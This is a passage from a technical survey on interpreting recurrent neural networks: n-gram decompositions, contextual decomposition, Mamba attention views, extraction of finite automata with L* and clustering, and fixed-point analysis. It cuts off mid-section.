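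| Task | N-gram terms only | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, accuracy | 85.3% | 84.9% |
| IMDB film reviews, accuracy | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| AG News topics, accuracy | 91.3% | 91.6% |
| Relations between nouns, F1 | 59.7 | 62.2 |
| Names of people, places and organisations, F1 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 111.1 | 110.1 |
| Wikitext-2, perplexity | 140.2 | 136.8 |
| Wikitext-103, perplexity | 115.2 | 113.3 |

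The n-gram networks do as well as GRUs at judging sentiment and slightly worse at predicting words. They do clearly worse only on relations between nouns.

Other variants show which parts of the form matter. A network that kept only the longest term, which covers the entire text so far, reached 85.0% on SST-2 but 50.2% on IMDB, no better than guessing. The IMDB reviews run to more than 400 words, and in the longest term every word after the first acts only through its matrix. A network that used the plain network's formula for $A$ reached 80.8% on SST-2, but its training failed to converge on IMDB and AG News.

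The n-gram form is therefore sufficient for much of this work, but an ordinary GRU with the same accuracy may rely instead on the part that the expansion leaves out.

### Negation in trained networks

The other test does concern what ordinary networks learned. Sun and Lu trained standard networks on SST-2 and extracted the terms from the finished weights. They selected words that were more than three times as frequent in texts of one polarity as in the other, and used a language-processing tool to keep only the adjectives. This left 73 positive adjectives, such as "enjoyable", and 47 negative ones, such as "tedious". They compared each adjective's own score with that of the bigram formed by putting "not" in front of it.

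In the GRU and the LSTM, a bigram such as "not tedious" generally had the opposite sign to its adjective, whether the adjective was positive or negative. Among the networks built from n-gram terms, those with the GRU's or LSTM's formula showed the same pattern. The one with the plain network's formula did not learn that negating a negative adjective expresses praise.

This is good evidence that "not" pushes the output the other way, but the scores measure only the bigram's term. In the two-number example, −2 outweighs the +1 of "good". If the term were −0.5, it would still have the opposite sign, but "not good" would come out at +0.5, weakly favourable. A linear term can also show a reversal where the gate only deletes, as in the GRU example above. With 120 adjectives, it would be easy to run every bigram through the network and check the terms against the real outputs.

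Sun and Lu also tested intensification on a version of the data with five grades, from very negative to very positive. At first, all the networks handled "very" far worse than "not". Sun and Lu suspect that the cause is the training data, which contain "not" 4,601 times and "very" only 1,729 times. They then trained their n-gram networks on the average of all hidden states in a text, so that the label influenced what the networks learned about more fragments. In these networks, "very" generally strengthened an adjective and "not" weakened it. This result applies to the purpose-built n-gram networks, not to standard GRUs.

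### Networks that split exactly

Some researchers have avoided the approximation by designing networks without a remainder. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, gave each input symbol its own matrix and its own offset vector:

$$h_t = W_{x_t}h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}.$$

This is the linear recurrence above with $A(x) = W_x$ and $u(x) = b_x$, except that $W_x$ and $b_x$ are learned for each symbol and can take any values. A fragment's contribution can be computed exactly and doesn't depend on what came before it.

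They trained such a network with 216 hidden units to predict the next character of Wikipedia text, using an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. It reached 1.58 bits per character (lower is better), while a GRU and an LSTM with the same parameter budget both reached 1.59. With one sixteenth of the parameters, it reached 1.92 and the GRU reached 1.83. On a larger and more varied collection of text, its best result was 1.36, compared with 1.1 for an LSTM of similar size. A linear network that used the same matrix for every character reached only 3.1 on the Wikipedia text, so most of the performance depends on selecting the matrix according to the input character.

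The constant offset of this network's output layer by itself gives the frequencies of single letters in the training text. Adding the contribution of the latest character gives a good prediction of the next letter, for all 27 characters. So Foerster and colleagues could read the network's bigram statistics from its weights without running it.

Longer fragments explain individual predictions. After "annual reve", the network predicts "n", as in "revenue". If we subtract the contribution of "annual", it predicts "r", as in "reverse". The average contribution of a character falls quickly over about ten characters, then more slowly. When Foerster and colleagues kept only the contributions of the most recent characters, predictions improved rapidly as the number kept rose to about ten, then levelled off.

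They also completely explained a smaller network with 35 hidden units, which had to track the nesting depth of two kinds of brackets, each from 0 to 5, and report the depths one step late. Because the update is linear, one can rewrite the hidden state in new coordinates without changing what the network does. In suitable coordinates, 12 numbers hold the current depths, with a single 1 marking the depth for each kind of bracket. Another 12 hold the depths from the previous step, and the remaining 11 have no noticeable effect. The matrix for "[" moves the 1 for square brackets up one place, unless it is already at 5, and doesn't change the depth of the other kind.

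Here the matrices describe the counter in a few lines. A list of n-gram terms would have explained it poorly, because the number of possible bracket strings is unlimited and their separate scores would not make the counter obvious.

Lee, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2017), in *Recurrent Additive Networks*, simplified the LSTM until its memory became an exact weighted sum of the inputs:

$$c_t = i_t \odot Wx_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \left(i_j \odot f_{j+1} \odot \cdots \odot f_t\right) \odot Wx_j.$$

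On Penn Treebank, the medium-sized version had a perplexity of 81.9 with 4.23 million recurrent parameters, while an LSTM had 82.7 with 6.77 million. A version without even a tanh at the output had a worse perplexity of 85.5 on Penn Treebank, but it matched the LSTM on a text collection about a thousand times larger, with 47.2 compared to the LSTM's 47.5.

This sum looks like the n-gram expansion, but its weights also depend on earlier text. The gates $i_t$ and $f_t$ depend on the previous output as well as the current word, so the weight on "not" in "not good" can change with what came before "not". We have to run the network on a particular text to find it. Lee and colleagues computed these weights for some sentences and drew an arrow from each word to the earlier word with the largest weight. The arrows often linked verbs to their subjects and objects. A large weight is only a hint of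 influence, since the word's vector and the output layer also affect the result.

The same algebra works for a standard LSTM, whose cell state is a weighted sum of past candidate updates. But each candidate update depends on the previous hidden state, so the sum does not isolate each word's contribution.

### Dividing up the output of an LSTM

To assign parts of an LSTM's output to words, we have to decide how to divide the effect of the nonlinear steps among them. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, gave two ways to do this, and in both the words' shares add up exactly to the output. The first gives each word the change in $\tanh(c_t)$ at the step where the network reads it. The second first multiplies each word's contribution to the memory by all the later forget gates, so it counts only what remains at the end.

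The two methods can give very different results even when the memory holds a single number. Suppose the first word sets it to 0.8. At the second word, the forget gate closes almost completely, erasing that value, and the word sets the memory to 0.4. With an open output gate and an output weight of 1, the output is $\tanh(0.4) = 0.38$. The first method assigns $\tanh(0.8) = 0.66$ to word one and −0.28 to word two. The second assigns 0 to word one and 0.38 to word two. The second seems more sensible here because nothing remains of the first word, but both methods meet the requirement that the shares add up to the output.

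Murdoch and Szlam chose between the two methods by testing the rules each produced. They looked for phrases of one to five words with consistently high shares, ranked them, and built a classifier that gives the answer attached to the highest-ranked phrase it finds. On one task, answering questions about films from Wikipedia articles, the phrases included "written by" followed by a name. The LSTM answered 80.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 74.3% for rules from the second method, 69.4% for rules from the first, and 57.4% for rules from a standard gradient-based method.

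The phrases capture much of what is useful for the task. However, these percentages compare each classifier with the correct answers, so they don't measure how often the rules agree with the LSTM. Murdoch and Szlam list sentences from film reviews that the LSTM got right and the rules got wrong. One favourable review calls a film a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess", which matches the negative rule for "mess". To get this right, the LSTM must have combined "mess" with the words around it.

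A word's share also varies from text to text. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) therefore averages the change that a word makes to the state over all its occurrences in a data set. In an LSTM trained on Penn Treebank, "he" and "she" had similar average effects, and "for" had a very different one. But averages can hide patterns like negation. In the two-number example, "good" changes the polarity by +1 normally and by −1 after "not". If "not" comes before it one time in ten, the average is +0.8, which is wrong in both cases.

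Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition, which scores phrases instead of single words. It splits the hidden state into $h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$, where $\beta_t$ comes from a chosen phrase alone and $\gamma_t$ from everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. The method passes both parts through the LSTM step by step. At a tanh or a gate with several inputs, it calculates how much each input adds when the inputs arrive one after another, and averages over all the orders. For two inputs,

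$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big].$$

When the LSTM multiplies a gate by a value, each of which is a sum, the method expands the product. It adds a term to $\beta_t$ if both factors come from the phrase, and to $\gamma_t$ if the term mixes the phrase with other words.

To measure negation, Murdoch and colleagues took the score of a phrase such as "isn't very interesting" and subtracted the scores of its two halves. In the two-number example, this gives $-1 - 1 - 0 = -2$ for "not good", which equals the bigram's term. In an LSTM that classified 87.2% of film reviews correctly, these interaction scores clearly separated negated praise from negated criticism and were among the largest of all interactions. When the scores were computed by removing words one at a time instead, the two groups overlapped noticeably.

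Murdoch and colleagues also looked for reviews containing a long phrase whose sentiment was the opposite of the whole review's, and measured how well each method separated positive phrases from negative ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, contextual decomposition scored 0.74 and a simple gradient method 0.61. The better of Murdoch and Szlam's two methods scored 0, because it rated the negative phrases higher than the positive ones. Contextual decomposition and Murdoch and Szlam's method both divide the LSTM's output exactly, but they gave different results for which phrases were positive.

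These checks compare the scores with human labels, so they reward a method for giving sensible answers. If an LSTM had learned something odd about a phrase, a faithful method would do worse on them for reporting it. Some details of contextual decomposition were also chosen because they gave better-looking results, such as always counting the constant offset first when averaging over orders. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, a 2020 paper that builds on the method, notes that the scores only approximate the effect of a word, because words interact nonlinearly and the method may divide the credit wrongly between a phrase and its interactions. The split $h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$ is always exact, but $\beta_t$ may still not be the true effect of the phrase. More generally, several explanations can fit the same network.

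### Mamba and other linear recurrent layers

Most of these results come from small networks of 2017 to 2022. Linear recurrent layers have since brought exact terms into much larger models. Unrolling Mamba's update, for example, leaves no remainder. If $C(x_t)$ reads the output from the hidden state and $B(x_j)x_j$ is what input $j$ adds to it, then

$$y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} M_{t,j}\,x_j, \qquad M_{t,j} = C(x_t)A(x_t)\cdots A(x_{j+1})B(x_j).$$

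*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) treats the numbers $M_{t,j}$ as an attention matrix. In a transformer, such a matrix gives the weight of each earlier position in the output at each later one. Researchers can therefore study Mamba with tools similar to the many already developed for transformers' attention matrices.

An exact sum within one layer doesn't give a list of word fragments for the whole model. In the first layer, $x_j$ is close to the vector of a single token, apart from some mixing with the few tokens before it. In a higher layer, $x_j$ can depend on every token up to position $j$, so a large $M_{t,j}$ shows that position $j$ matters but not which words made it matter. The model also has nonlinear steps outside the recurrence. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which examines explanations of image models, lists the obstacles to tracing relevance through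 Mamba: its activation function, its input-dependent recurrence, and a gate that multiplies the recurrence's output.

*LaTIM* (2025) argues that the attention-like views do not break contributions down finely enough across layers. It rewrites the computations of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 to keep each token's contribution separate, so that a method developed for transformers can combine the contributions across layers. Like contextual decomposition, LaTIM explains how the tokens of a given text affect one another. To claim from such scores that the network has learned a pattern, we would have to collect them over many texts and check that the pattern holds on new ones.

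## Which input histories does the network tell apart?

N-gram scores poorly describe a network like Foerster and colleagues' bracket counter, so we can instead ask which input histories the network treats as the same.

Two histories are equivalent for a machine if every continuation produces the same outputs after either. This idea goes back to John Myhill and Anil Nerode in the late 1950s. They proved that a finite automaton can recognise a language exactly when the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and that the smallest such automaton has one state for each class.

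For parity, we can write the outputs in a table, with a row for each history and a column for each continuation:

| History | followed by nothing | followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two rows differ, so parity needs at least two states. Any other history, such as 0110, repeats one of these rows however many columns we add, so two states are enough. For $a^nb^n$ the number of different rows has no limit, because each number of *a*s gives a different row. For example, the network must accept *bbb* after three *a*s and reject it after any other number.

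Two histories that differ in even one column are not equivalent, but they can match in any finite number of columns and still not be equivalent. For example, the 42-state automaton from the first section switches to the opposite of parity once it has read twenty 0s in a row. Its table is identical to the table for parity as long as each history and its continuation total fewer than 20 symbols.

### Grouping the hidden states

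The oldest extraction methods search for the classes among the hidden states. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divide the space of hidden states into groups and treat each group as a state of an automaton. They fill in the transition table by starting from the group that contains the initial hidden state, feeding in each symbol, and noting which group the network moves to. The network's output determines whether each group is accepting or rejecting. A standard algorithm then merges any groups that lead to the same result for every continuation.

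Omlin and Giles formed the groups by quantisation, which means cutting the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals. If we cut both units of the ReLU parity network at 0.5, we get four cells. The network's hidden states fall in three of them, the cells containing $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Merging the last two into *odd* gives the two-state automaton for parity.

Dividing each unit's range into two intervals gives 256 cells for 8 units and about $10^{15}$ for 50 units. When Weiss and colleagues tried quantisation on GRUs and LSTMs with at least 50 units per layer, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

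Clustering avoids this explosion by forming groups only where hidden states occur. The usual algorithm, k-means, places a chosen number of centres so that hidden states lie close to their nearest centre. This works best if the states form clumps. Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, plotted 400 hidden states from each of several small trained networks and counted about nine clumps for a GRU and nine for an LSTM. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and can exaggerate the gaps between clumps. In networks trained on sentiment, they found that words causing the same transition tended to have the same sentiment, and that the words leading to the accepting state were mostly positive.

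But the distance between two hidden states doesn't reliably show whether they are equivalent. In the parity network that keeps a running total of the 1s, totals of 3 and 4 are close together but give opposite outputs, while 3 and 99 are equivalent. If the totals range from 0 to 100 and we run k-means with two clusters, it will split them at roughly 50, so each cluster will contain both odd and even totals.

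### Learning the automaton from queries

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, $L^*$, groups histories by their outputs instead. It fills each cell of a table like the one above by running the network on that cell's history followed by its continuation. Each run is called a membership query.

For parity, $L^*$ starts with the empty history and the empty continuation, then extends the history by each symbol. The extension 0 gives the same row as the empty history, but 1 gives a new row, so 1 becomes a second state. Its extensions, 10 and 11, give rows that the table already has. The table is now *closed*, because every transition has a destination. It must also be *consistent*, meaning that two histories with the same row still have matching rows when the same symbol is added to both. If they don't, $L^*$ adds a continuation that separates them.

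The algorithm then proposes an automaton with one state for each distinct row and makes an equivalence query to check whether the automaton matches the network on every string. If it doesn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a string on which they differ. $L^*$ uses the counterexample to extend the table, then repeats the process. If both kinds of query are answered correctly, it finds the smallest matching automaton in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states.

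Membership queries are easy to answer, but answering an equivalence query exactly would require checking the trained network against an automaton on infinitely many strings, which is impossible. Weiss and colleagues found a way to answer it approximately. They build a second automaton from the hidden states, beginning with a single region that contains all of them, and compare it with the $L^*$ automaton by following both from the start state, shortest strings first.

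If the network classifies a string differently from the $L^*$ automaton, that string is a counterexample. In other cases, two histories reach the same region of hidden states but different states of the $L^*$ automaton. Because that automaton is as small as possible, it must accept some continuation from one of the two states and reject it from the other. Weiss and colleagues add this continuation to both histories and run the network on the resulting strings. If the network classifies either string differently from the automaton, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the network does tell the two histories apart, and Weiss and colleagues split the region.

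In the parity network, for instance, the empty history and the history 1 both begin in the single region, while the $L^*$ automaton puts them in separate states, *even* and *odd*. The network gives them different outputs, 0 and 1, as the automaton predicts, so the region is too coarse.

Every split after the first uses a trained support vector machine, a classifier that leaves as wide a margin as possible between two sets of points. It draws a curved boundary around the new hidden state and adds exactly one region. The first split is cruder, so that the search doesn't stop too early on a tiny automaton. It takes the ten units in which the conflicting hidden states differ most and splits each unit's range in two, which can produce up to 1,024 regions.

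Weiss and colleagues tested the method on the seven Tomita grammars, a benchmark of small languages over two symbols whose automata have at most five states. One grammar contains the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. For each grammar, the method took under two seconds to recover the correct automaton from a trained GRU. They then trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on the languages of random automata with five or ten states. With a 30-second limit, 36 of the extractions produced an automaton for exactly the target language. One extraction stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton that matched its LSTM poorly.

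Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, work in the other direction. State merging starts with many states, typically a tree with one state for each prefix of the sample strings, and combines those that behave alike. They report faithful automata for all seven Tomita grammars and find that using more data for extraction helps. In Van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks, states merged similarly during training.

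### Networks that had learned another rule

The email classifier in the first section had a perfect test score but accepted "25.net". Weiss and colleagues found the same kind of failure in several other networks.

One LSTM was trained to recognize strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It classified all 20,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. After 9.5 seconds, $L^*$ proposed the correct automaton for the task. After another 85 seconds, the search found the string "aca11", which the network accepts although it contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. The network also accepts "blw11" but rejects "dnm11". After 400 seconds, the automaton had grown to 118 states and the search hadn't converged.

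A GRU trained on simple bracketed lists also scored 100% on its training and test sets, but it accepts "[S,", a list with missing items and no closing bracket. Extraction reached 441 states before time ran out.

The GRU trained on balanced brackets had correctly classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings, with brackets nested up to 11 deep. $L^*$ first produced an automaton that could handle brackets to a small depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one, up to eight. The search for counterexamples then found an unbalanced string that the network accepts. Weiss and colleagues also tried answering the equivalence queries with up to 1,000 random strings of each length. In the same 400 seconds, this method reached only depth two and found no errors by the network.

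These counterexamples are the firmest results that extraction offers, because anyone can check them by running the network on a string such as "aca11". The size of an automaton is also informative. This method adds a state only when actual strings require it, so 118 states are evidence of a complicated network. Large automata are less useful as explanations. For the email network, $L^*$ proposed an automaton with 134 states after about three minutes, and its accuracy on the training set was nearly random. We still don't know what this network learned instead of the rule for email addresses.

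### What agreement proves

Suppose extraction does end with a small automaton that agrees with the network on 1,000 random strings. If the two differed on more than 0.3% of such strings, a sample of that size would have shown a difference with 95% probability. But 1,000 random strings of length 100 would miss the difference between parity and the 42-state automaton 96% of the time.

Convergence doesn't prove that the extracted automaton matches the network either, as Weiss and colleagues point out. A network could implement the 42-state automaton and store the current run of 0s in a unit that none of the cuts divides. The search never follows a path beyond a region it has already explored, so it could accept the two-state automaton for parity after a few short strings, without running the network on twenty 0s.

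Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, show that an extracted automaton can describe a transformer's behaviour on shorter strings but match it less well on longer ones. They extended the method to automata with more than two possible outputs and applied it to small transformers trained on strings of length 32. For the six languages the transformers could learn, it recovered the exact target automaton in 17 of 18 runs. In one of these languages, a position on a row of three squares moves left or right with each symbol. The extracted automaton was correct in all three runs for this language, but it matched the transformers' outputs only 95% of the time at the end of strings of length 100.

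Even perfect agreement would not show which algorithm the network uses, since parity networks can give the same answers by flipping a bit or by keeping a running total. The regions found during extraction show where the network places each class of histories in its hidden-state space, but not which features of those hidden states it uses.

### How stable is extraction?

In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) compared clustering with $L^*$. They trained 3,600 networks (3,200 according to the appendix). These were LSTMs, GRUs, and two kinds of second-order network, which multiply the inputs by the hidden state. The tasks were the Tomita grammars and four languages of balanced brackets with two to eight kinds of bracket. They repeated each setting with ten random initialisations and measured how much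 the accuracy of the extracted automata varied.

For well-trained networks on the Tomita grammars, clustering and $L^*$ were about equally accurate, but $L^*$ sometimes produced automata with far too many states. For the grammar of strings with even numbers of both symbols, which needs four states, some of its automata had more than 200. The automata from clustering usually had fewer than ten states.

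The gap was larger on brackets. The accuracy of automata extracted from GRUs and from one of the second-order types varied between initialisations by 16 to 22 percentage points with $L^*$ and by 5 to 15 with clustering. Many $L^*$ automata extracted from LSTMs and GRUs did worse than guessing. For the other second-order type, O2RNN, accuracy varied by only 0.5 to 3 points with both methods.

Dave and colleagues also stopped some of the Tomita training runs early, at about 85% accuracy. $L^*$ then failed to extract valid automata from LSTMs and GRUs on two grammars, while clustering still produced fairly stable automata. They conclude that clustering is the better choice, especially for imperfect networks.

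This conclusion depends on the purpose of extraction. The accuracies appear to compare the automata with the grammar's labels, not with the network's outputs. If a network is right 85% of the time, a faithful automaton should reproduce its errors, which may take hundreds of states. A four-state automaton extracted from such a network may describe the grammar better than it describes the network. The comparison also favoured clustering because, for each network, Dave and colleagues extracted five automata of different sizes by clustering and kept the one with the best validation score, but extracted only one with $L^*$.

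These points don't excuse the results on brackets. The GRUs reached almost 100% accuracy there, so an automaton that does worse than guessing can't describe them well. Dave and colleagues observe that $L^*$ depends heavily on the first counterexamples it receives, which is a particular problem for bracket languages. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has no tolerance for noise, so a few odd classifications can add many states.

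### Weighted automata and the Hankel matrix

The automata so far treat any difference between two histories as a reason for another state. A weighted automaton can instead measure how large the differences are. It holds a vector of $d$ numbers, multiplies it by a matrix for each symbol, and reads out a number at the end:

$$F(x_1 \dots x_n) = w^\top A(x_n)\cdots A(x_1)\,h_0.$$

This is a linear recurrent network without offsets, and $d$ is its number of states. If the network has offsets, as Foerster and colleagues' does, we can add a state that always equals 1. Dave and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Rabusseau, Li and Precup that linear second-order networks are equivalent to weighted automata.

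The table of outputs for all histories and continuations is called the Hankel matrix. Its entry for history $p$ and continuation $s$ is

$$H_{p,s} = F(ps) = \big(w^\top A(s)\big)\big(A(p)\,h_0\big),$$

where $A(p)$ and $A(s)$ are the products of the matrices for $p$ and $s$. The history enters only through the $d$ numbers in $A(p)h_0$, so the rank of the matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows, is at most $d$. Conversely, if the rank is $r$, some weighted automaton with $r$ states produces all the outputs, and none with fewer states can.

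For parity, the table at the start of this section has rank 2. If we write the outputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the second row is the negative of the first and the rank falls to 1. The corresponding weighted automaton has one state, a number that changes sign each time the input is 1. A weighted automaton can therefore need fewer states than an ordinary one. For example, the full table of the 42-state automaton has rank 22 with outputs of 0 and 1. An ordinary automaton would need infinitely many states to match a network that outputs the number of *a*s minus the number of *b*s, because that network must distinguish infinitely many histories. A weighted automaton needs only two, because each entry in the table is the history's difference plus the continuation's difference, which gives the table rank 2.

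A trained nonlinear network's table rarely has exactly low rank, because small variations in the outputs make all the rows slightly different. We can still approximate it with a low-rank table by using the singular value decomposition, which writes the table as a sum of rank-one tables ordered by size. The singular values are the sizes of these parts. Keeping only the $k$ largest parts gives the rank-$k$ approximation with the smallest total squared error.

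But a small singular value can reflect a real distinction. With all 2,047 binary strings up to length 10 as both histories and continuations, the table for parity has two singular values of about 1,023.5, and the rest are zero. The table for the 42-state automaton differs in only one of its roughly four million entries, the one for twenty 0s, which adds a third singular value of about 1. Random errors of around 0.01 in every entry would alone produce singular values of up to 0.9. Keeping only the two large values would recover parity but lose the exception. Singular values rank distinctions by how much of the chosen table they account for, so a rare but important distinction can come last.

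### Comparing a network with a known automaton

If we know which automaton generated the data, we can check directly whether a network merges and separates the right histories. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed tests for this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They applied the tests to transformers, but the tests use only the model's outputs, so they also work for recurrent networks.

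The usual test checks whether the model's predicted next symbol is legal. Vafa and colleagues show that a model can do well on this test without tracking the game at all. Their example is a simplified Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random always makes a legal move if no column is full. With columns 1,000 discs high, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. To tell two positions apart, we may need a continuation long enough to fill a column in one but not the other.

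They therefore compare whole continuations. The boundary between two histories is the set of shortest continuations that are legal after the first history but not after the second. In the *compression* test, both histories lead to the same true state, so the boundary should be empty, and a pair scores zero if the model produces any boundary. In the *distinction* test, the histories lead to different states, and the model is scored on recall and precision. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's boundary that is correct.

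The main experiment in "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" used taxi routes in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. The paper trained transformers on the turns of three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. It also tested whether a linear probe could recover the current intersection from each model's internal state.

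| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In the first model, the probe found the right intersection 91% of the time, yet the model usually predicted different sets of legal continuations for two routes to the same place. So the location could be decoded, but the model did not consistently base its predictions on it. As a result, when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from this model fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half the turns.

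The compression test may be too strict, since one wrong continuation is enough for a score of zero. Vafa and colleagues also count a turn as allowed if its probability is above 1%, so a change from 0.9% to 1.1% can create a boundary. However, they also reconstructed one street map from the random-walk model's routes and another from correct routes with errors added at the same rate. The map from the routes with added errors was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips don't account for the model's errors.

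Two transformers trained on the board game Othello looked equally good on the older tests. However, the one trained on championship games failed to treat most openings that lead to the same position as equivalent, while the one trained on synthetic games did well. On small seating puzzles, GPT-4 found every solution but scored only 0.21 for compression. The eight language models tested scored between 0.08 and 0.53.

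### Does the observer create the automaton?

Researchers extracting an automaton from a network have no known automaton to compare it with, and they have to decide how to divide up the hidden states. Kolen (1993) argued in *Fool's Gold* that this decision can produce an automaton that isn't in the network. He starts from the same definition of a state as the Myhill-Nerode theorem.

Kolen's first argument concerns networks in which small differences grow. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. The output is A, B or C, depending on which third of the range the number is in. Starting from 0.300 and 0.301, the outputs agree for the first seven steps. At the eighth, the numbers are 0.800 and 0.056, so the outputs are C and A. However finely we divide the range, each region contains numbers with different futures, so the extracted automaton appears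 to jump at random between states even though the rule is deterministic. Kolen showed the same effect in a network with three tanh units. He started it from 1,000 points within 0.01 of a central point, and after seven steps they were on both sides of the output threshold.

Kolen's second argument is about the choice of measurements. He imagines a point moving around a circle at constant speed, while an observer writes "l" or "r" at regular intervals, depending on which side the point is on. The record consists of runs of *l*s and *r*s whose lengths differ by at most one. The records for all possible speeds form a language that a finite automaton cannot recognize without a stack. If the observer divides the circle into three parts instead of two, the language belongs to a still more complex class. The point moves the same way in both cases, so Kolen concludes that the complexity comes from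 the observer.

Omlin and Giles's extraction results support part of this objection. Their algorithm could extract different automata from the same network, all consistent with the training set.

Some researchers replied by building the discrete states into the network. In 1993, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth replaced the smooth activation with a step function, so that each hidden unit could take only two values. Kolen was not impressed: such a network clusters its states only in the way a digital circuit does, and efficient algorithms for learning automata already existed. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, use a softer version. Their network learns $k$ centres $s_1, \dots, s_k$ along with its other weights. After each ordinary update, which gives a vector $u_t$, it computes

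$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_t \cdot s_j/\tau)}, \qquad h_t = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i.$$

When the temperature $\tau$ is low, one $\alpha_i$ is close to 1 and the hidden state is almost exactly one of the centres. A GRU trained in this way on the simplest Tomita grammar had ten centres available but used only as many as the smallest automaton for that grammar has states. The states are now part of the network rather than chosen by the observer, but this method doesn't help with an ordinary network that is already trained.

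Another reply is to group hidden states by their effects. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, extract automata by dividing up a network's functional behaviour, without regard to its weights or layout. $L^*$ also partly satisfies Kolen's definition, since it separates histories only when some continuation changes the output. If small differences keep growing in a network, $L^*$ should keep finding new states until it runs out of time, instead of settling on a neat automaton. The argument about measurements is weaker for a network that accepts or rejects strings, because the task fixes what counts as an output. It still applies when the outputs are probabilities and the researcher must choose a threshold, such as Vafa and colleagues' 1%.

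The first argument is more serious for some networks than for others. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, acknowledge that trained networks can get worse on long strings because their learned states are unstable. They give a way to set the weights of a second-order network so that its states remain stable. This proves that such a network can represent a stable automaton, but not that training finds one. In Chung and colleagues' noise experiments, small disturbances shrank in the trained tanh network and grew in the token-gated one. Researchers can run the same check on any network before they extract an automaton from it.

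Wiles, Blair and Bodén note in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can hold the states of a finite automaton as regions of their hidden space, but can also learn languages that no finite automaton recognises. If we extracted automata from a network that has learned to count, as in $a^nb^n$, we would get a larger automaton each time we allowed longer strings. Wiles and colleagues explain such networks by the path the hidden state follows through the hidden space.

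## What do the network's dynamics show that it has learned?

To describe that path, we can hold the input constant and see where repeated updates take the hidden state. It may settle at a fixed point, go round a repeating sequence of states, or keep wandering. David Sussillo and Omri Barak published the standard method for finding the fixed points in 2013, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied it to their sentiment classifiers. For a constant input $x$, define

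$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(h, x) - h\rVert^2,$$

which is half the squared distance that one update moves the hidden state. A computer starts from many hidden states and adjusts each one to make $q$ smaller. If $q$ reaches zero, the result is a fixed point. If the search gets stuck at a small positive value, the result is a slow point, where the hidden state lingers without stopping.

The next step is to compute the Jacobian at each of these points. Along the direction that belongs to an eigenvalue $\lambda$, a small displacement shrinks or grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every

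$$\tau = \frac{1}{\big|\ln|\lambda|\big|}$$

steps. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives $\tau = 1.4$, and the network forgets the displacement almost at once. An eigenvalue of 0.999 gives a memory of about 1,000 steps. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and rotate the displacement, as in the 120-degree rotation that counts modulo 3.

### A one-bit memory

A network with a single unit is enough to show the method at work:

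$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t + x_t).$$

With $x = 0$, the fixed points are the solutions of $h = \tanh(2h)$, which are 0 and about ±0.957. The Jacobian at a fixed point $h$ is $2(1 - h^2)$, which is 2 at zero and about 0.17 at the other two. Small displacements from zero therefore double at each step, while those from ±0.957 shrink to about a sixth of their size. Every positive state converges to 0.957 and every negative state to −0.957, so without input the network stores one bit, the sign of its state.

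If the state is −0.957 and a single input $x$ arrives, the next state is $\tanh(x - 1.915)$, which is positive only if $x$ exceeds 1.915. After a smaller input, the state returns to −0.957.

A constant input can be much weaker. As $x$ rises from zero, the lower stable point and the unstable point move towards each other. They meet when $x \approx 0.533$, at $h = -0.707$, where the Jacobian equals 1. For larger $x$, only the upper fixed point is left, so the state must eventually go there. The table gives the number of steps the input must last for the state to stay up after the input returns to zero.

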